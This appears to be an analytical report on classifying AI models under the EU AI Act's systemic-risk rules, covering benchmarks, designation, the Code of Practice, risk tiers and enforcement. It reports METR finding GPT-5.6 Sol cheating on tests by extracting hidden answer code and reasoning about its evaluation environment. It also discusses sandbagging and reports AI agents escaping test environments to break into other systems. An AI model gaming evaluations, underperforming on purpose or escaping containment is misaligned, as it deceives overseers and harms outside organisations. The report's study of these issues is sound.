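The research organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

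| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval is very wide because several of the most informative long tasks are left with no data.

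How cheating is scored also changes how a model compares with a reference model. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If Mythos were the reference model, Sol would be below it under METR's standard method but far above it at more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had been unable to cheat. METR used other evidence, namely OpenAI's benchmark results and the general trend in capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR made this assessment under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the text, but says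 it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, including by performing below its ability. METR's findings don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed, and cheating to get a higher score is the opposite behaviour. But testers can't assume that a low score reflects a model's full ability.

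A provider could also lower the score by training the model to fail the chosen tests or by using poor prompts. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the regulator got a much higher score using the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's score would take precedence.

They also expect providers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations, because customers read benchmark results. That deterrent is weaker when two harnesses produce very different scores for the same model, because a provider could advertise the higher score and give the regulator the lower one without falsifying either.

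The errors don't all push a classification in the same direction:

| Error in testing the model | Effect on its score | Likely classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions | up or down | either |
| Weak elicitation | down | wrongly left out |
| Answers leaked into training | up | wrongly included |
| Test rejects correct solutions | down | wrongly left out |
| Cheating counted as success | up | wrongly included |
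| Cheating counted as failure | probably down | wrongly left out |
| Deliberate underperformance | down | wrongly left out |

The same error has the opposite effect if it affects only the reference model. For example, weak elicitation of the reference model lowers the threshold and may place models in the systemic-risk class that don't belong there.

Most of these errors can leave a capable model out of the class, and a provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has little reason to correct them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high score from a clean test. To rely on a low score, an assessor would need to know the harness, the effort setting, the number of unfinished answers and whether anyone had tried to get a better result.

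### Adding tests for dangerous behaviour

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model may be behind the frontier on general tests and still be able to help with a cyber or nuclear attack. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability proposal, recommends a "dual trigger" that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks.

The assessment would have two stages, starting with the cheap capability tests and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control on all general-purpose models. A model with low scores and no warning signs would normally need no more testing. More capable models, and those intended for sensitive areas such as medicine or critical infrastructure, would then get detailed tests for specific risks, including cyber offence and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

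The proposal doesn't specify how the two triggers combine. If a model had to meet both, a highly capable model that refused every harmful request in the tests could stay out of the class, even if users later found a way around its refusals. If either were enough, a much weaker model could enter the class because it behaved dangerously in one area.

The second version is difficult to apply automatically because Article 51(1)(a) of the Act refers to high-impact capabilities, not to a tendency to cause harm. A failed safety test can't satisfy that condition by itself, so a weaker but dangerous model would have to enter the class through designation. A tool could still refer a model that fails a safety test to a person for review.

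Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature but describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as early work. His example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the measure that produced 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. A second trigger may therefore catch models that the first one misses, but it has the same problems of elicitation and scoring.

### Which risks do common benchmarks test?

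Prandi and colleagues examined how far a provider could use its existing benchmark results as evidence about the risks in the Code of Practice. They classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Most of the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The other four benchmarks were Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the Code lists. Prandi and colleagues then compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the experts most closely. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The model then labelled the full set.

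It found no questions at all about evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Only five tested autonomy. Because the Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, Prandi and colleagues grouped them under its four main risks themselves:

| Risk | Question labels | Share reported | Labels for the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
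| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuasion or deception |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such threats |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions about false statements and social bias, and a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question counts as a false statement. Of the 844 labels for loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those come from exam questions about ethical theories. A model could answer those questions perfectly and still resist its operators' instructions. Some questions also have more than one label, so the same question may count twice toward the percentages.

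Using a language model to label the questions adds uncertainty. Gemini found about 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. Good agreement on the validation sample also doesn't show that Gemini can reliably recognise questions on rare topics. If 31 of the 194,955 questions concern offensive cyber skills, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average.

Gemini apparently applied some other labels too freely. It labelled 6,649 MMLU questions as tests of processing images, sound or other media, although most only describe such material in text. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these errors but argue that the gaps are too large for labelling mistakes to explain. That seems right for evading oversight or self-replication, which a multiple-choice exam could hardly test. The exact counts for cyber and weapons questions are less reliable.

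Prandi and colleagues' choice of benchmarks also limits their result. They selected general tests that large developers commonly report, plus Humanity's Last Exam, and left out coding benchmarks and confidential evaluations, so their finding doesn't mean that nobody tests for cyberattacks or loss of control. The gap matters much more for a dual trigger and for the risk assessment that follows classification than for classification under Article 51(1)(a), which depends on a model's general level of capability. A provider with excellent records of MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA scores would still have almost no evidence about three of the Code's four main risks.

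## What does the law do when a model's class is disputed or unclear?

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays in the systemic-risk class until the Commission accepts its provider's arguments for removing it. The status of a highly capable model below that threshold is much less settled. The AI Act's wording seems to put it in the class and require its provider to notify the Commission, but the Commission's guidelines don't currently call for notification. The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, though accounts of its first four months of enforcement mention no such decision.

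### Contesting the presumption

A provider that wants its model out of the class must send its arguments with the notification. Under Article 52(2), it must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines allow two lines of argument. The provider can show that the model doesn't match the most advanced models and therefore lacks high-impact capabilities. Or it can concede that the model has those capabilities but show that it still presents no systemic risk.

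For the first argument, the provider should submit what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. These results can be forecasts, for example from "scaling analyses", because notification may be due before training begins. A provider could train small versions of the model with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, plot their scores against compute and extend the curve. The guidelines strongly advise adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, training techniques, and expected tool use and context length.

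Such a forecast is better evidence about average performance across several benchmarks than about one dangerous skill, because compute predicts performance on a single task less well. It also depends on the developer sticking to its plan, and could be far too low if the developer later adds a lot of reinforcement learning.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". A provider that notifies in January and releases in September therefore can't rely on progress its competitors make in between. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so if two models have the same forecast scores, one at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 3 × 10^26.

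The burden of proof is on the provider. The guidelines say the Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, but they give no example or score that would meet this standard. The phrase suggests that the provider needs to raise obvious doubt but doesn't need to establish certainty. Article 52(3) sounds stricter, because it refers to a provider that "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. A close result would probably fail either test. A provider has a poor case if its model's benchmark total is within the sampling error of a leading model's, but should have a good one if the model performs like GPT-4 did in 2023.

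A provider can't argue that safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests or filters that block them, take its model out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. A further, practical reason is that if safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

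This leaves few cases in which the second argument could succeed. The guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk, and it is hard to think of one whose lack of systemic risk doesn't depend on safeguards or restricted access.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in January, arguing that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk, and the training run passes 10^25 FLOP in April. If the Commission accepts the arguments in March, the model is presumably never classified that way. If it accepts them in June, the provider has all the duties from April until it learns of the decision. A provider that waited for the decision before starting its risk assessment would have been in breach for those two months, even though the Commission accepted its arguments.

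Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear it and give it access to the file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. Even after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have rested on incomplete or misleading information.

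The Act seems to have no set procedure for reclassifying a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Under Article 52(2), providers submit their arguments against classification with the notification, and the Act's reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. The Commission could still consider a late request, but neither provision requires it to. Outdated models above the threshold may therefore stay in the class for a long time.

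### Strong models below the threshold

On the wording of Article 52(1), if a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP matches the world's best on every test, its provider has to notify. The article ties notification to "the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities rather than reaching an amount of compute.

The guidelines describe the duty more narrowly, requiring notification when a model meets "a requirement leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities. According to two footnotes, the only such requirements are the 10^25 threshold and the one-third rule for modified models, unless a delegated act (a Commission measure that amends or supplements a law) creates others. On this reading, an excellent test result alone does not trigger the duty to notify. Recital 112, which the European Commission cites here, also refers to "the requirements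 that lead to the presumption".

Other official explanations support the opposite view. They include the non-binding summary that the European Commission displays above Article 52 on its AI Act Service Desk, and the Commission's FAQ entry about the changes of August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

| Text | What triggers notification | Does the 6 × 10^24 model trigger it? |
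|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | having high-impact capabilities | yes |
| Recital 112 | a requirement that leads to the presumption | no |
| Guidelines | the compute threshold or the modification rule | no |
| Summary of Article 52 | the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities | yes |
| FAQ entry | knowing that the model is "one of the most advanced" | yes |

The last two rows carry little weight because both texts are simplified, and the FAQ entry may use "most advanced" as shorthand for models above the threshold. The main conflict is between the article and the guidelines. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override its clear words, so the wider duty has better textual support. But the narrower reading has some practical support, because the notification must contain the information "necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement, which is difficult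 to provide when no official test exists.

A provider that follows the guidelines is probably safe from a fine for not notifying, because the Commission would have to prove intent or negligence against a company that had relied on the Commission's own document. But the footnotes cover only notification. Under the same guidelines, a model is in the class once it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must comply from then on. The provider of the 6 × 10^24 model may therefore have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents without having to notify the Commission.

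A company would take a risk by arguing that the capability route isn't usable until delegated acts specify the tests. The guidelines expect such acts, but Article 51(1)(a) doesn't require waiting for them. The cautious course is to keep a record of the comparison with leading models, start on the Article 55 duties and ask the AI Office whether it wants a notification. A company may hesitate to ask, because asking invites scrutiny that its competitors can avoid by staying silent.

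A delegated act could add a benchmark threshold, such as the combined score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, to cover capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Until then, the Commission largely has to find these models itself.

### Designation and reach

The Commission can designate a model in two ways, which differ in when the systemic-risk duties start. If the model already had high-impact capabilities and the provider failed to notify the Commission as required, the duties apply from the date the model first had those capabilities, and the provider may also face a fine. If the Commission instead finds under Annex XIII that the model is equivalent to those in the class, the duties start when it informs the provider. The second way fits the 6 × 10^24 model better because, according to the guidelines, its provider had no duty to notify.

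*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) goes through the Annex XIII criteria. These include the examples in recital 111, as well as the number of parameters and the training compute, for which the Commission can substitute training time, cost or energy consumption. For reach, the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users in the EU market, and the Commission can also consider the number of registered end users.

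Carey objects that the Act doesn't specify whether the Commission must use all the criteria or how to weigh them. Under Recital 111 (as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website), the decision should rest on "an overall assessment", so no single criterion is supposed to be decisive. A mapping tool can collect facts about each criterion, but it has no formula for turning them into a result.

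The scientific panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, has 60 independent experts and had first met by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. An employee who has seen a model's test results could use the whistleblower tool, and this may be the Commission's most likely way to learn of an undeclared model.

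The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. A competitor's much better model might count as a new reason. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

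Reach is the criterion that could put a popular but mediocre model, such as the one with eighty million users, in the systemic-risk class. Another of the Joint Research Centre's 2025 studies, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes a way to measure it. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example through a chatbot, a programming interface or an image generator. Providers would report their user numbers every month, and the AI Office would add them up. Providers with a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face additional oversight.

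The argument for this is that small harms add up. A slightly biased answer matters little to one person, but similar answers given to millions of people every day could shift public opinion, even if the model lacks frontier capabilities.

User numbers are in one respect better evidence than benchmark scores, because most companies already track them. But a provider may record a firm that builds an app on its model as one customer, even if the app has ten million users, and the provider of an open-source model can't see who runs it. User counts would be most reliable for companies that offer their own chatbot and least reliable for open-source models, whose providers have the most to lose from a wrong classification.

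The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a simple rule of this kind, placing duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). A similar user threshold for AI models would be easy to put into a tool. CADE notes that such a threshold could also bring more providers under the rules and would require regulators to develop expertise in societal harms such as misinformation.

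### The dispute over "systemic risk"

Designating a mediocre model because it is popular may conflict with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, so if that definition controls, a mediocre model can't present systemic risk however many people use it. But Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the criteria in Annex XIII include the number of users.

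The European Commission's descriptions of systemic risk differ. Its questions and answers of March 2025 described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". Its guidelines, four months later, called them risks "specific to the most advanced" models. Under the guidelines, a provider can show that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can still designate that model afterwards. The Commission appears to treat impact as a separate ground for designation. This reading fits the Act's definition of systemic risk poorly, but without it the criteria in Annex XIII based on user numbers would have little purpose.

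Hacker and colleagues also disagree with the Commission in arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. On their reading, the model must also present a risk that is significant, specific to those capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products built on it. Otherwise, they write, a highly advanced model would be in the class even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from presenting systemic risk.

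The guidelines rule out that example because guardrails are mitigations. Still, Article 52(2) partly supports Hacker and colleagues, because it allows that a model can have high-impact capabilities without presenting systemic risk. But it also weakens their case by treating such a model as an exception that the provider has to prove. The two readings lead to nearly the same result for a model above the compute threshold, which is in the class unless its provider shows otherwise.

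The two readings differ for models below the threshold. On the Commission's reading, good enough evidence of frontier-level capability puts the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model in the class. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, someone would also have to show that the model's risks are significant and can spread, and none of the benchmarks in the proposed basket measures that.

Hacker and colleagues also examine what "specific" could mean. If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, almost nothing qualifies, because older models present the same categories. If it refers to capabilities that the most advanced models share with other models, such as writing text, widespread discrimination and false information could also qualify. They would prefer this broad reading but conclude that the law supports a middle one, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most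 advanced models than in the rest.

Under the middle version, if an older model already gives attackers almost as much help as a frontier model does, the risk isn't systemic, however serious it is. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the Act and would separate the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which providers have extra duties. They also object to the moving reference point, because a model could leave the class even though its risks haven't changed. This objection applies mainly to models classified on capabilities alone, since the compute presumption doesn't lapse when competitors improve.

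Carey goes further, arguing that the Act makes uncertainty about these models a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. In his view, "systemic risk" is a label for what regulators don't know. Lawmakers define high-impact capabilities by comparison with existing models, set thresholds based on past ones and leave much of the content of systemic risk to a code that the affected companies help to write. He compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. By the time scientists questioned whether catching the large fish was damaging the stocks' genetics, the assumption that sparing small fish protects stocks was already written into law.

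Carey is persuasive about models near or below the threshold, but he overstates the problem for the largest ones. He claims that the threshold gives no certainty in advance, but a company planning a training run far above it knows that the presumption will apply. He also claims that the threshold rests on an assumption that models below it lack the potential for systemic risk, but Article 51 contains no such assumption.

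### ESM3, a dangerous model that may not be general-purpose

All these procedures apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that may not qualify as one. A user gives ESM3, developed by the company EvolutionaryScale, part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download a version of the smallest.

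Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements, which they based on the model's documentation, are subjective and unconfirmed by measurement. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The paper gives a reason to test ESM3, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

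They argue that ESM3 falls into a legal blind spot. The Act doesn't define "significant generality". Recital 98 supports classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning by predicting missing parts of the data). The guidelines weigh against that classification, because their indicative criterion calls for generating language, images or video, and ESM3 generates proteins. Their examples of models outside the definition also include one trained only to model physical systems.

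Qureshi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to include ESM3. Paragraph 20 makes an exception for a model that doesn't meet the criterion but still displays significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures and label functions, among other tasks, and someone could argue that these are distinct enough. That argument would probably fail, because the tasks are all about proteins and the guidelines exclude even a speech-generating model if it does only a narrow set of tasks.

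The compute figure that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest model also appears to be wrong. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, but the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.5 × 10^21, which is 165 times lower. Their figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter model, which would reach it after a little over two passes through the same data. If so, the downloadable model that worries them most is also below the criterion's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Dropping the language requirement from the guidelines, one of the remedies they propose, would then not be enough to bring that model into scope.

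Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation as a short-term remedy. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which they take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They may be right, but the annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, and the entry would fit a large language model that can also read protein sequences just as well. The Commission would first have to decide that ESM3 is general-purpose, although its own guidelines suggest otherwise. It could do so, since the guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, but the provider would have good grounds to challenge the decision.

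A more secure but much slower solution would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

### The record since August 2026

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, which is more credible than Mondaq's date of 29 August. Mondaq's date can't be right because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

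One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to explain how they comply with the transparency and copyright rules. The other set, whose recipients the Commission hasn't named, covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. None of the reported questions requires a provider to justify its model's class. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk by now, so the Office seems to be starting from the providers' own classifications.

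ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission could easily miss a little-known model whose provider has no clear duty to notify, since it can miss incidents even at two of the best-known AI companies.

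Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The proceedings would concern how the companies handle risk, not whether their models belong in the systemic-risk class.

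None of these accounts mentions a designation, an accepted rebuttal or a published list of systemic-risk models. The press would probably have reported the designation of a well-known model, but it might have missed an accepted rebuttal, because the guidelines require the Commission to inform the provider but not the public. Article 52(6) sets no date for publishing the first list.

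## Once a model is classified, do its duties still depend on uncertain capabilities?

Classification determines which duties a provider has, but how much it must do to meet them still depends on the model's uncertain capabilities. Article 55 does not specify which tests and safeguards to use. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, and that detail depends on what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology. A provider can therefore be sure of its model's class and still not know whether it can release the model, to whom, or with which safeguards.

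The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. It has ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

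### The risks every signatory has to assess

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting security flaws automatically.
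- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must consider the four specified risks for every systemic-risk model, however weak the model is. It must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and decide which of them are systemic. A tool can list the four specified risks from the model's classification alone, but not the other systemic risks.

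The provider then writes scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2), tests the model (Measure 3.2) and estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). These estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate". If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

### Tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four specified risks. A tier describes a measurable level of capability, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The Code sets no tiers. Under Measure 1.1, the provider describes them in its Safety and Security Framework, along with the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will reach the next tier, and can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

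OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes one such document. For chemical and biological risks, a Tier 2 model can meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment.

The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. OpenAI may be right, but Measure 4.1 lets a provider replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the specified four, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. Based on the published summary, OpenAI seems to fall short of the measure, though the full version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

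When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. Measure 4.1 names three kinds of uncertainty that the margin should take into account:

- the risk itself may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out what the model can do
- the safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them

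The Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". If Tier 2 begins at a score of 25% on a set of attack tasks, one provider might act at 15% and another at 20%. Each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A provider that is unsure how well its model can hack therefore has to count that doubt against releasing it. By contrast, a provider doesn't have to notify the Commission just because its true compute might be above the threshold.

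### How thoroughly the provider has to test

Appendix 3.2 calls for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it the tools its users are likely to have. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

This is a higher standard than Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for classification, where they thought relative scores were enough. Risk assessment depends on what an attacker could do with the model, whether or not competing models could do the same. A provider therefore can't assume that the scores it used to argue about its model's classification will also satisfy Article 55. Those scores may not cover the relevant capabilities, since common benchmarks contain almost no questions about offensive cyber skills.

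Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. The teams also need engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that lower the model's score.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. A provider that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may proceed without one, but it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

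### Lighter treatment for models similar to a safe one

The Code reduces some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2.1, the reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

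Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model. Its provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general capability and of the specific risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And the provider must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions for a risk doesn't need outside evaluators to assess that risk before release (Appendix 3.5) or afterwards (Measure 3.5). If it meets them for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report on the model (Measure 7.6). It still has to run its own tests and report serious incidents.

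This seems well suited to models above 10^25 FLOP that have fallen behind the frontier. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in a statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many more.

But the provider must have enough information about the reference model. The Code assumes that providers have this information about their own models. For another company's model, a provider would need everything required for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. A newcomer with one mediocre model above the threshold therefore can't use a rival's stronger model as its reference to claim the lighter treatment, even if public benchmarks clearly show the gap. Established companies benefit most because they have older models of their own.

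Showing that two models are equally capable is also difficult. Suppose the reference model and the new model each solve 30 out of 100 cyber tasks. If their sampling errors are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±13 percentage points, so the new model could be noticeably better. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 1,800 tasks, which is a lot for a quick test. Under the Code, providers should allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so a clearly lower score would make a much better case than an equal one.

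The status can also lapse if the reference model stops qualifying, perhaps because new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than its provider thought. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

Commitment 6, on cybersecurity, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But a provider's security commitments can then change when an unrelated company publishes the parameters of a more capable model.

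### One model from class to safeguards

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, accepts that it is in the systemic-risk class, and wants to let anyone download the model.

Cyber offence is one of the specified risks, so the provider has to assess it. In one of its scenarios, a small criminal group with modest skills uses the model to break into hospital networks. Suppose the provider adopts the cyber tiers that OpenAI uses:

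| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

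These descriptions still need a test. Suppose the provider builds 40 simulated networks and decides that Tier 2 begins when a model can break into 25% of them. With a basic harness, the model breaks into 6, or 15%. The sampling margin is about ±11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%. This suggests Tier 1 but doesn't quite rule out Tier 2.

The engineers then give the model better tools and more computing time, and it breaks into 11 networks, or 27.5%. The margin of error is now about ±14 points, so they can't be sure that the model is in Tier 2 either. But under Appendix 3.2, the provider should use the higher score if the criminal group could plausibly set up the same tools. Once the provider adds its safety margin, it has little choice but to treat the model as Tier 2.

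That decision changes what the provider has to do. Its framework might pair the possible findings with safeguards like this:

| Finding | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, with a clear margin | training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of public reports of misuse | anyone can download the model |
| Tier 2 reached or not ruled out | also filters on inputs and outputs, and vetting of users who want help with security work | only through the provider's own service |
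| Tier 3 reached or not ruled out | also stricter security during development | a few vetted testers, or none until the safeguards are ready |

The pairings of safeguards with tiers are hypothetical, since Measure 5.1 lists refusals, filters and staged access as examples but doesn't assign them to tiers. It also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them, taking into account how the provider releases the model. This is hard to achieve with a downloadable model, because the provider can't run filters on other people's computers, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

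In this example, if five more of the 40 break-in attempts succeed, the provider can't offer the download it had planned. The model's training compute, its class and the Article 55 duties that a mapping tool would list are the same in every row of the table.

### What developers do when they can't rule a capability out

OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, for example, it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology as a precaution. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

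GPT-6 Astra is a more recent case, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra. That is the level above "High", which OpenAI had given its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SiliconANGLE.

Before it had an answer, OpenAI expanded its safety tests, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

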